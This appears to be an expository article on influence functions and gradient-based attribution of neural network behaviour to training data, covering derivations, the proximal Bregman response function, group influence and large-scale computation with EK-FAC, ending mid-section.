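# Influence functions and gradient-based attribution of neural network behaviour and internal representations to training

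## What it means to attribute behaviour to training

Training data attribution means scoring training examples by their effect on a chosen property of the trained model. The property may be external, such as the probability of an answer, or internal, such as the activity of one component. Gradient-based methods use derivatives to estimate this effect without retraining the model. The best known of these methods, the influence function, comes from 1970s statistics, and since 2023 researchers have applied it to language models with tens of billions of parameters.

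In a simple example from *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) looked at the completion "George Washington" after the prompt "The first President of the United States was". They searched part of the training text for the passages with the largest estimated effect on the completion's probability. For a model with 810 million parameters, the search returned an account of the 1792 election and Washington's second inauguration, a page on James Buchanan that continues into a list of presidents, a web article about the presidents "before" Washington, and a paragraph on the handover to John Adams. Each contains a phrase similar to "first President of the United States", followed later by Washington's name.

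The sentence here is the query, the input (with its output) on which we want to explain the model's behaviour. The log-probability of "George Washington" is the observable, the differentiable number that the method attributes to training examples.

The list may explain the completion, but web text repeats this fact so often that deleting any one of those passages would almost certainly leave the completion unchanged. Whether the top passage is "responsible" therefore depends on what the score estimates. Influential passages can also indicate how a model produces its answers. *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), Anthropic's plain-language account of the same work, argues that if a model splices together remembered text, the influential passages should contain nearly the same thoughts as its answer, whereas passages related only by theme suggest that it has learned something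 more abstract.

### Parameters, loss and training steps

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which we write as a single vector $\theta \in \mathbb{R}^D$. In the largest model Grosse and colleagues examined, $D$ is about 52 billion.

The loss measures how badly the model does on an example. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each from those before it, so for a sequence $z$ of $T$ tokens the loss is

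$$L(z,\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(z_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1}).$$

A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it one per cent. The aim of training is to reduce the average loss over all $N$ examples, $J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$.

The gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter separately:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_1},\dots,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_D}\right).$$

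It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a training step moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. For the plainest method, stochastic gradient descent with one example $z$ at a time, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the step as

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_t),$$

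where the learning rate $\eta_t$ sets its length. Large models take each step on a batch of many examples, and their optimisers also rescale the gradient, which makes it harder to say what any one example did. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters that the developers saved at some moment. A run of many thousands of steps may leave behind only a short series $\theta_{t_1},\dots,\theta_{t_K}$, and anyone who wants to study the history of the model afterwards has to work from that.

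Two further derivatives do most of the work in attribution. The directional derivative is the rate at which a function $f$ changes when the parameters move in one given direction $v$:

$$D_v f(\theta) = \lim_{h \to 0}\frac{f(\theta + hv) - f(\theta)}{h} = \nabla f(\theta)^\top v.$$

A training step moves the parameters in a known direction, so the dot product of the query's gradient and the training example's gradient predicts, to first order, how much the step changes the query's loss.

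The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss,

$$H_{jk} = \frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial \theta_j\,\partial \theta_k},$$

and it describes curvature. In a direction of high curvature a small move raises the loss on the rest of the data sharply, so the other examples hold the parameters in place and one example can do little. In a flat direction the same push carries much further. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of the "resistance" of the other training points. An influence function is the derivative of an observable with respect to the weight of one training example, and it combines the two gradients with this inverse. For a model of 52 billion parameters the Hessian would have about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries, so nobody ever writes it down.

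### What there is to see inside a network

The activations of a network are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. They change with the input, while the parameters stay fixed once training ends. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each token position carries a vector $h$ through the layers, and every layer adds to it: $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell$. Here $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is the output of attention, which moves information between positions, and $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ is the output of a small feed-forward network that works on each position alone.

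Attention splits into heads that run in parallel. Each head computes how much position $t$ should draw on position $t'$:

$$A_{t,t'} = \operatorname{softmax}_{t'}\!\left(\frac{q_t^\top k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right),$$

where $q_t$ and $k_{t'}$ are linear functions of the activations at the two positions, $d_{\text{head}}$ is their length, and the softmax turns the results into weights that sum to one. (The standard name for $q_t$ is also "query". It has nothing to do with the query in attribution.)

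An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a novel has mentioned "Mrs Ramsay" and the text reaches "Mrs" again, the head attends to "Ramsay" and makes it more likely as the next word. The induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that records, at each position, which token came before. It then looks for positions where the recorded token matches the current one. The average weight $A_{t,t'}$ that a head puts on these positions is a score for how strongly it behaves this way. The score is differentiable, so it can serve as an observable, just as the probability of "George Washington" can.

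Other methods look for directions in the activations. A linear probe is a classifier, $\hat{c} = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$ with $\sigma$ the logistic function, trained on labelled examples to detect a concept such as "this text is a refusal" from the activations $h$ of one layer. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that needs no labels. It learns a long list of directions $\phi_i$, called features, and approximates each activation vector as $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, with nearly all the $\alpha_i$ equal to zero. Many features track something that a person can describe. Both methods produce a concept direction, and the projection of the activations onto it is again a number that one can differentiate.

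It is less certain how much a concept direction reveals about the model. A probe may detect information in the activations even if the network never uses it. Barez and colleagues therefore count something as a feature only if changing it also changes the behaviour associated with the concept. They warn that even a direction that steers refusals may not be the only way the model represents refusal. Attributing such a direction to training data does not resolve these doubts.

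Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" to mean the organisation of activations, features and transformations that together produce a behaviour. An induction head paired with a previous-token head is a small, well-understood example.

### Three questions that often run together

Koh and Liang start by asking what would change if a training example $z$ had been absent. The direct answer is the leave-one-out effect, $f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta)$, where $\hat\theta_{-z}$ are the parameters of a model trained without $z$. This is a clear counterfactual, but Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, point out that scoring $n$ examples this way takes $n$ retrainings, and *Concept Influence* (2026) calls the approach computationally prohibitive even for small models. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining, by approximating how the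 trained model would respond to a tiny change in the example's weight. Koh and Liang consider removing an example and Grosse and colleagues consider adding a copy, but to first order the two effects differ only in sign.

In large corpora, the leave-one-out effect can also understate the influence of redundant examples. If a thousand passages teach the same fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each gets a score near zero even though together they account for the behaviour. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the general point that leaving out single examples misses the interactions between them.

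Attribution can also measure how much the loss on a query changed when a particular training run used an example. This can be very different from how much the final loss would change if the run skipped that example. Suppose a model has a single parameter that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each number it trains on, as it does with loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$ and learning rate $\frac{1}{2}$. Training on 10, 1, 2 and 3, in that order, moves the parameter to 5, 3, 2.5 and finally 2.75. For the query 6, the step on 10 cuts the loss from 18 to 0.5, a fall of 17.5. Without that step, the parameter would end at about 2.13 and the final loss would be 7.5 instead of 5.3, a difference of about 2.2. This is much smaller than 17.5 because later steps undo most of the first step's effect, and the two numbers would be equal if 10 came last.

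Methods that add up such movements over the whole run can give different scores to two identical examples that came up at different times. Zhang and colleagues count this as an advantage over leave-one-out effects and influence functions, which must give duplicates the same score. It is an advantage only for finding out what happened during training. When deciding which data to delete, it seems right to score identical examples equally.

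Influence functions can estimate how sensitive an internal component is to a training example's weight. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) proposes scores of this kind for single neurons, attention heads and sparse autoencoder features, because researchers can often work out what a circuit computes but not where in the training corpus it came from. The mathematics is the same, since one can take the derivative of any differentiable quantity, but the result is harder to interpret. If a passage has a high score for an induction head, giving it slightly more weight would strengthen that head, other things being equal. This does not show that the passage helped to create the head, which may have formed long before the model reached the parameters at which one takes the derivative, or that a given behaviour depends on the head. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss strongly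 nonlinear events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

A score for a component also differs from influence broken down by layer, though the two are easy to confuse. Anthropic reports that, for particular queries, influence in the bottom and top layers relates to wording, while influence in the middle layers relates to theme. This breakdown still concerns influence on the model's output. It shows which layers' parameters would have to change to alter that output, but not what any component in those layers computes.

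### Attribution to inputs and to components

The word "attribution" has two other common uses, and both take the trained model as given. Input attribution identifies which parts of the prompt mattered for an output. In the president example, it might highlight "first" and "President". Component attribution identifies which neurons, heads or layers mattered during a single forward pass, the computation that turns one input into one output. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) contrasts input attribution methods, which produce heatmaps over tokens, with influence functions, which trace a prediction back to training examples.

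Zhang and colleagues argue that attributing behaviour to inputs, to model components and to training data involves the same techniques: perturbation, gradients and linear approximation. This seems right as a description of the mathematics, but the claims are not equally easy to check. To check a claim about a prompt or an attention head, one changes it and runs the model again, which takes seconds. A claim about training data concerns the parameters the model would have had if trained on different data, so checking it properly means training another model. Many published attribution scores have therefore never been checked this way.

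Attribution to training can reveal the cause of a model's errors when inspecting the model may not, as an experiment by Koh and Liang shows. They trained a logistic regression to predict which of 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital, but first removed from the training data 20 of the 21 children under ten who had not been readmitted. This left four children, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. Its coefficients did not make the cause obvious, since 14 of the 127 input variables had a larger coefficient than the one that marked a patient as a child. But when Koh and Liang scored each training example's influence on the prediction for one misclassified child, the four children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. The three who had been readmitted pushed the prediction towards the wrong answer, and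 the fourth pushed it towards the right one.

Papers use different sign conventions for influence. In Zhu and Cangelosi's, a positive influence on the query's loss marks a harmful example, because giving that example more weight raises the loss. *Explaining Black Box Predictions* uses the opposite sign, so a positive score marks an example whose removal would lower the model's confidence.

### Origins in statistics

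Frank Hampel introduced the influence curve in 1974 as a tool of robust statistics, the study of estimates that hold up when some of the data are bad. Let $T(F)$ be the value of an estimate when the data follow a distribution $F$, and mix in a small share $t$ of data that all lie at one point $x$, written $\delta_x$. The influence curve is the rate at which the estimate moves:

$$\mathrm{IC}(x) = \lim_{t \downarrow 0} \frac{T\big((1-t)F + t\,\delta_x\big) - T(F)}{t}.$$

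For the mean, the influence function equals $x$ minus the mean, so a single outlier can shift the estimate by any amount, while for the median it stays bounded. Hampel used the influence function to study the choice of estimator, whereas attribution takes the estimator (the training procedure) as fixed and ranks the data points.

R. Dennis Cook's 1977 deletion diagnostics for regression measure how far a fitted model moves when one observation is dropped. In linear regression, a short formula gives the exact answer without refitting. This exact change can differ from the estimate given by the derivative with respect to the observation's weight in the training loss. For example, the mean of 10, 1, 2 and 3 is 4, and removing the 10 lowers it to 2, but the derivative, scaled to a full removal, predicts 2.5. The gap is large because there are only four data points, and it would be negligible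 with a million if none dominated the fit. Early researchers could compute exact changes because their problems were tiny. Koh and Liang mention a 1980 study with 24 observations and 10 parameters.

Koh and Liang applied influence functions to neural networks in 2017, approximating the product of the inverse Hessian and a vector without building the matrix. Their derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and that the model has reached that point. Neural networks satisfy neither condition, so Koh and Liang compared their predictions with the results of retraining a convolutional network of 2,616 parameters. Six years later, Grosse and colleagues computed influence scores for a model about twenty million times larger. At that size, they tested whether their algorithm accurately computes its intended approximation, but left open how well that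 approximation describes the effects of training.

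## Influence as a derivative at the trained model

The influence function takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose that the training loss $J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$ has a single lowest point $\hat\theta$, and that training has reached it. Give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ and find the new minimum:

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; J(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta).$$

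The curve $\hat\theta(\epsilon)$ is the response function. Every example already carries a weight of $1/N$, so $\epsilon = 1/N$ adds a second copy of $z$ and $\epsilon = -1/N$ deletes it. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every small $\epsilon$

$$\nabla J(\hat\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

Now differentiate both sides with respect to $\epsilon$, remembering that the parameters depend on it:

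$$\big[\nabla^2 J + \epsilon\,\nabla^2 L\big]\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\hat\theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ the bracket reduces to the Hessian $H$ of the training loss, and so

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The minus sign is there because extra weight on $z$ moves the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss on $z$. For an observable $f$, the chain rule then gives

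$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = \nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

This is the formula of Koh and Liang, who took $f$ to be the loss on a test example. It is also the directional derivative $D_v f(\hat\theta)$ in the direction $v = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, so an influence score is a slope at the trained model. The estimated change in $f$ from deleting $z$ is this slope times a step of $-1/N$, or $-\mathcal{I}_f(z)/N$.

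The inverse Hessian noticeably changes influence estimates even in a simple classifier. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so without $H^{-1}$ every training image of a 7 counts as helpful for recognising a given 7. With $H^{-1}$, many of the 7s are harmful, because the model treats them as very different from the test image.

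The sign of a score also depends on the choice of perturbation. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, reduce the weight of $z$ instead of raising it, so their formula has no minus sign. Replacing a loss with a log-probability also flips the sign. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* standardises the scores across the training set, so each score is meaningful only relative to those of the other examples. From here on, a positive $\mathcal{I}_f(z)$ means that more weight on $z$ raises $f$.

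### Fitting a mean

Consider a model with one parameter, $\theta$, fitted to the numbers 1, 2 and 6 with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$. The average loss is lowest at the mean, 3, and its second derivative is 1. At $\theta = 3$ the gradient of the loss on the 6 is $3 - 6 = -3$, so $\theta$ increases at a rate of 3 per unit of weight added to the 6. Deleting the 6 means $\epsilon = -\frac{1}{3}$, so the estimated change is $-1$. This gives an estimated new fit of 2, while refitting to 1 and 2 gives 1.5.

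In this case we can write down the whole response function:

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \frac{3 + 6\epsilon}{1+\epsilon} = 3 + \frac{3\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}.$$

The influence estimate follows the tangent, $3 + 3\epsilon$, while the true curve bends away from it. The influence formula accounts for losing the 6's upward pull on the parameter, but it still uses the full Hessian, a third of which came from the 6. Dividing by the remaining curvature, $\frac{2}{3}$, gives the correct step, $-1.5$. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) studies this correction, called the one-step Newton approximation, and shows that its estimate of the new parameters is exact for quadratic losses. However, it needs a new matrix inverse for every deletion.

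For the mean of $N$ numbers, the estimated effect of deleting any one number is too small by the same factor, $(N-1)/N$, so the ranking of the examples doesn't change. The estimated effect of adding a number is too large. For example, the tangent gives a mean of 4 after adding a second 6, but the actual new mean is 3.75.

A curved observable introduces a further error. Suppose the observable is the loss on the query 1, which is 2 at the original fit. The chain rule predicts that removing the 6 will lower this loss by 2, and the actual fall is 1.875. The two figures are close only because two errors nearly cancel. The parameter moves further than predicted, but the query's loss flattens out as it moves.

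### Where neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training has reached it, that the loss is twice differentiable, and that its Hessian is invertible. Neural networks typically violate all of these conditions.

A network with more parameters than training examples usually has many minima, and the one it ends up in depends on the starting point and the optimiser. There is then no single "model trained without $z$" for the formula to estimate. (A derivation that treats training as random, which comes later, does without convexity.)

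Developers also tend to stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save computation or avoid overfitting. The convolutional network that Koh and Liang used had not converged after 500,000 iterations, and another 500,000 cut its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. If the gradient of $J$ is not zero at the trained parameters $\theta^s$, the optimality condition already fails at $\epsilon = 0$, so the response function does not pass through the trained model.

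The inverse Hessian does not exist if the loss is flat in some direction, because the curvature there is zero and the formula divides by it. If training has not converged, some curvatures may also be negative. In those directions, the formula predicts that giving an example more weight will make the model fit it worse.

The formula can also be inaccurate when the loss is not differentiable everywhere. Koh and Liang trained a linear classifier with the hinge loss $\max(0, 1-s)$, which is two straight pieces joined at a corner. The second derivative is zero on both pieces, so the Hessian doesn't reflect how close an example lies to the corner, and the formula greatly overestimated the influences. When they kept the trained classifier but used a slightly rounded hinge in the formula, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the results of retraining.

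### Damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix

Researchers make two repairs. One is damping, which replaces $H$ with $H + \lambda I$, where $\lambda > 0$. In a direction with curvature $h$, this changes the multiplier from $1/h$ to $1/(h + \lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the multiplier barely changes where the curvature is 1, but it falls from 10,000 to about 99 where the curvature is 0.0001. If $H$ has negative eigenvalues, $\lambda$ has to be larger than the absolute value of the most negative one.

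Damping is numerically convenient, but it also changes what the score estimates. Adding the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \hat\theta\|^2$ to the training objective and repeating the derivation gives exactly $(H + \lambda I)^{-1}$. A damped score therefore describes a model that is penalised for moving away from its current parameters. As $\lambda$ grows, the curvature matters less, and the ranking approaches that of the plain dot product between the two gradients. *Steering by Influence* (2026), a paper on weighting the data used to steer a model's activations, compares its curvature-corrected scores with these uncorrected dot products. It argues that the correction favours influence specific to a concept over changes that disturb the model broadly.

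The other repair replaces the Hessian by the Gauss-Newton matrix. Write $y_i(\theta)$ for the network's outputs on example $i$, $B_i$ for the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the parameters, and $\ell_i(y)$ for the loss as a function of those outputs. The chain rule splits the Hessian of one example's loss in two:

$$\nabla^2_\theta L(z_i,\theta) = B_i^\top\big(\nabla^2_y \ell_i\big)B_i + \sum_k \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial y_k}\,\nabla^2_\theta\, y_{i,k}.$$

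The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ keeps only the first part, averaged over the examples. The usual losses, cross-entropy and squared error, are convex in the outputs even though they are not convex in the parameters, so $G$ has no negative eigenvalues and $G + \lambda I$ always has an inverse. The second part involves second derivatives of the network itself. It vanishes if the outputs are linear in the parameters, or if the loss is already flat with respect to the outputs. The working formula becomes

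$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta^s)^\top (G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^s),$$

and Grosse and colleagues used this version for language models, with further approximations to make $G$ manageable.

### The proximal Bregman response function

After these repairs the formula looks like a rough approximation to leave-one-out retraining, and earlier researchers had found that in neural networks it often predicts the results of retraining badly. Bae and colleagues argue that it is a good approximation to something else. They define the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which in up-weighting form is

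$$\theta^b(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N D_i\big(y_i(\theta),\, y_i(\theta^s)\big) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2.$$

Here $D_i$ is the Bregman divergence of the loss,

$$D_i(y,y^s) = \ell_i(y) - \ell_i(y^s) - \nabla \ell_i(y^s)^\top (y - y^s),$$

the height of the loss at the new output $y$ above its tangent at the old output $y^s$. For the squared-error loss $\frac{1}{2}(y-t)^2$ with target $t$, it is half the squared distance between the old and new outputs. For cross-entropy it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new predicted probabilities depart from the old ones. The true labels cancel out in both cases.

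The objective thus keeps the model's parameters and its predictions on the training data close to their original values while changing the loss on $z$. Deleting $z$ here means making the trained model worse at $z$ while changing everything else as little as possible. When $\epsilon = 0$, the objective no longer includes the term that changes the loss on $z$, so $\theta^s$ is the minimum whether or not training converged.

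Differentiating this objective as before gives the Gauss-Newton matrix because the Bregman divergence has zero slope at the old outputs, which makes the part of the Hessian that Gauss-Newton leaves out exactly zero. The derivative of the PBRF at $\epsilon = 0$ is therefore exactly $-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^s)$. *Steering by Influence* accordingly describes the damped Gauss-Newton formula as the exact influence for a different object.

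### Five sources of discrepancy

Bae and colleagues set up a series of procedures to see where the PBRF departs from leave-one-out retraining. The series starts with full retraining and ends with the computed score, changing one thing at each step.

The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original initialisation and retraining from the trained parameters. When a quadratic loss has many minimisers, gradient descent converges to the one nearest its starting point, so the two starting points give different models. Adding the damping penalty then produces the proximity gap, and replacing the training loss with the Bregman term produces the non-convergence gap. The other two errors arise in estimating the PBRF itself. The linearisation error comes from using a first-order approximation, and the solver error comes from computing the matrix inverse only approximately.

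Part of the non-convergence gap is the effect of training for longer. Suppose that training on 1, 2 and 6 stops early, at $\theta = 2$. If one deletes the 2 and then trains to convergence, the parameter rises to 3.5, a change of 1.5. But it would have risen to 3 with the 2 still in the data, so only 0.5 of the change is due to the deletion. Bae and colleagues call the other 1 a nuisance, and reasonably count it in favour of influence functions that they leave it out. The PBRF, however, also leaves out the 0.5 due to the deletion. It gives a change of 0, because the stopped model happens to fit the 2 perfectly and its gradient there is zero.

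For each model, the experiment deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and optimised each objective in the chain. Retraining from the trained parameters lasted half as many epochs (passes through the data) as the original training, and retraining from the original initialisation lasted one and a half times as many, beginning with the batches in their original order. The numbers in this selection from the results are average distances between the outputs of successive models on the training data. They are comparable only within a row because the scale of the outputs differs between tasks.

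| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| VGG13, MNIST | 7.389 | 4.872 | 8.601 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
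| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

MNIST and FashionMNIST are sets of small images, and VGG13 and ResNet-20 are convolutional networks. Logistic regression satisfies the assumptions, and every discrepancy disappears. In the networks, nearly all of the discrepancy comes from the three gaps rather than the two errors. The five distances add up to an upper bound on the total discrepancy, so they are not shares of it. The transformer is the only language model in the experiment, and its two errors are larger relative to its gaps than those of the other networks, which is a reason for some caution in applying the result to language models.

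Bae and colleagues also compared predicted changes in test loss on MNIST for five networks. Influence estimates had Pearson correlations between $-0.55$ and 0.45 with retraining from the original initialisation, between $-0.28$ and 0.51 with retraining from the trained parameters, and between 0.81 and 0.99 with the PBRF. Rank correlations with the PBRF varied more, from 0.52 to 0.99. These figures are rough because they rest on only 20 deletions per network, but the contrast is too large to be explained by sampling error.

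The size of each discrepancy depends on how one trains the network and computes the scores. In a small network on MNIST, longer training shrank the non-convergence gap, greater width shrank the linearisation error, and stronger weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) shrank all five discrepancies. More damping lowers the linearisation error, because the model moves less, and the error in inverting the matrix, because the inversion is easier. But it also widens the proximity gap, so the scores agree better with a PBRF that is less like retraining.

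The agreement shows that the formula computes a definite quantity accurately, which is valuable to anyone trying to improve the algorithms, but it doesn't show that this quantity is the one a user wants. Bae and colleagues reply that most uses of influence functions never required exact retraining. In one test, they gave random labels to a tenth of the training images and ranked all the images by their PBRF influence on their own loss. Checking the top fifth of the ranking was enough to find more than 80 per cent of the mislabelled images, so the PBRF is good enough for finding bad labels. But a claim that a model would have lacked some behaviour without a certain document concerns a model trained from scratch without that document, and the warm-start and proximity gaps can make the score differ from the effect of that retraining.

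### Scores as predictions of further training

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, take a similar view but prefer a more ordinary procedure as the standard. They consider someone who has a finished model and its training data, but has no checkpoints and cannot rerun the training. They argue that this person cannot measure how much an example contributed to the model, but can measure how sensitive the model is to the example now, by training it a little further with and without that example.

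Let $\Delta\theta(\mathcal{D},\xi)$ be the change in the parameters after further training on data $\mathcal{D}$, where $\xi$ stands for random elements such as the order of the examples. The proposed standard is

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[f\big(\theta^s + \Delta\theta(\mathcal{D}_{-i},\xi)\big) - f\big(\theta^s + \Delta\theta(\mathcal{D},\xi)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}_{-i}$ is the training set without example $i$. The subtraction takes out the effect of training for longer, and the average takes out the luck of the ordering. Bae and colleagues had tried a version without the averaging, and over four datasets its correlation with influence estimates was 0.52 to 0.92. That is well above plain retraining from the trained parameters (0.05 to 0.44), though below the PBRF (0.85 to 0.98).

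Existing gradient scores follow from this standard by Taylor expansion. If one approximates the training loss near $\theta^s$ by a linear function plus the damping penalty, the score becomes the dot product of the query's gradient and the training example's gradient. Keeping the second-order term gives the influence function plus a correction, which the usual formula omits, for the change in the example's own gradient as the model trains further. In the example of the model that stopped at 2, the correction raises the estimated effect of deleting the 2 from 0 to $\frac{1}{3}$. The true effect is 0.5, and the remaining error is the tangent error from the example of fitting a mean.

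Wei and colleagues tested the approximations on four tabular datasets, an image classifier and a language model fine-tuned to classify sentiment. They measured the cosine similarity between the gradient scores and the results of further training, averaging over 100 random orderings. The plain dot product of gradients generally did very well at first but got worse as training went on. The image classifier was the main exception to the strong start. Scores from the more stable influence methods held steady or improved, but never reached the dot product's peak. Both types of score did much worse on images and text than on tables. Averaging over more orderings raised the similarity in all cases, which supports the idea that gradient scores estimate an average over possible runs rather than the outcome of a single run.

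It is unclear how much further training to use. After too little, the effect is too small to measure, and after too much, the result no longer concerns the original model. This ambiguity comes from using an ordinary training procedure. The PBRF is precisely defined, but nobody trains models with a Bregman objective, and Wei and colleagues point out that the PBRF is close to influence functions by design.

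Which reading to use depends on the claim being made. Leave-one-out retraining shows what the model would have been like without an example. The PBRF describes the effect of a local edit to the finished model, and the further-training reading describes what the example would do if training resumed. On the last two readings, a high score is evidence that the finished model is sensitive to the example. The model may no longer be sensitive to an example that was important to how a behaviour developed.

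### Scores for groups

Often the interesting unit is a group of examples, such as all the documents from one website. If we add the same weight $\epsilon$ to every example in a group $S$, the derivation goes through with the sum of their gradients in place of a single gradient. Multiplying by $-\nabla f^\top H^{-1}$ preserves sums, so

$$\mathcal{I}_f(S) = \sum_{z \in S} \mathcal{I}_f(z).$$

Additivity is exact for the derivative, provided the observable does not depend on the group. The total loss on the removed examples does depend on the group, and Koh and colleagues note that influence on this loss is not additive.

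Deleting a whole group is a much bigger step than deleting one example, and the sum of the individual influence estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose we delete both the 2 and the 6 from the data 1, 2 and 6. The influence estimates are $+\frac{1}{3}$ and $-1$, which add up to $-\frac{2}{3}$ and predict a fit of about 2.33, but the actual fit is 1. Adding the exact leave-one-out effects, $+0.5$ and $-1.5$, also gives the wrong answer, a fit of 2. Both sums are wrong because each deletion removes some of the curvature that limited the effect of the other.

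Duplicates show the same problem in a purer form. Koh and colleagues consider a two-class linear classifier from which one removes $k$ identical copies of an example. If the copies supply a share $s$ of the curvature in their own direction, the Newton approximation to the effect on a prediction is

$$\frac{\mathcal{I}}{1-s},$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the summed influence estimate for their removal. When the copies supply 90 per cent of the curvature, the sum is too small by a factor of ten. A thousand passages that teach the same otherwise rare fact could be in this position, with even the sum of their scores far below the effect of removing them all. The share $s$ differs from group to group, so sums can also rank groups in the wrong order. With several different examples in a group even the sign may be wrong, and Koh and colleagues construct artificial data in which it is.

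On real data the sums did better than this theory would suggest. Koh and colleagues trained logistic regressions on five datasets and removed 1,700 groups from each, containing between 0.25 and 25 per cent of the training examples. They chose many of the groups to make prediction as difficult as possible, for example by clustering similar examples or by collecting those with large influence on one test point. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, although the predicted sizes were often far off, and usually too small. In a larger dataset of sentence pairs written by paid workers, retraining confirmed that the model did worse without the 35,000 examples from the most prolific worker, as their summed score had predicted.

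All of these models were convex, and Koh and colleagues left open whether the pattern would hold for neural networks. Results from Bae and colleagues suggest it may not. As they removed larger fractions of the data from a small network, the linearisation error rose sharply and the warm-start gap also grew, so for large groups the sum estimates even the PBRF poorly.

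## Computing influence in large networks

A model with one billion parameters has a gradient of one billion numbers, or 4 gigabytes at 4 bytes per number. Its Hessian has $10^{18}$ entries. Because the matrix is symmetric, only half of them need to be stored, but that half would still take 2 exabytes, the memory of about 14 million Nvidia H200 processors with 141 gigabytes each. Inverting a $D \times D$ matrix takes on the order of $D^3$ operations, here $10^{27}$, which would take about 30,000 years at $10^{15}$ operations per second.

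The influence formula needs only the product of the inverse with a vector, and it matters which vector. Multiplying the inverse by each training gradient would mean solving the problem millions of times. Because the inverse is symmetric, one can instead compute

$$v_q = (G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla f(\theta^s)$$

once for the query and then take the dot product of $-v_q$ with every training gradient. The methods in use differ mainly in how they approximate $v_q$.

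### EK-FAC step by step

Grosse and colleagues used eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), which comes from research on optimisers. EK-FAC starts from the fact that, for a language model, the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ equals the average of $gg^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient of the log-probability of tokens drawn at random from the model's own predictions. Using the real next tokens instead gives the empirical Fisher matrix, which has less favourable properties.

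The first step is to treat each layer separately, which sets all curvature between weights in different layers to zero. The block for a single layer can still be too large to store. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software library for attribution, uses the open language model Qwen2.5-1.5B in its benchmarks. A feed-forward layer of this model with $M = 1{,}536$ inputs and $P = 8{,}960$ outputs has 13.8 million weights, so its block of the curvature matrix has $1.9 \times 10^{14}$ entries, which take up about 760 terabytes.

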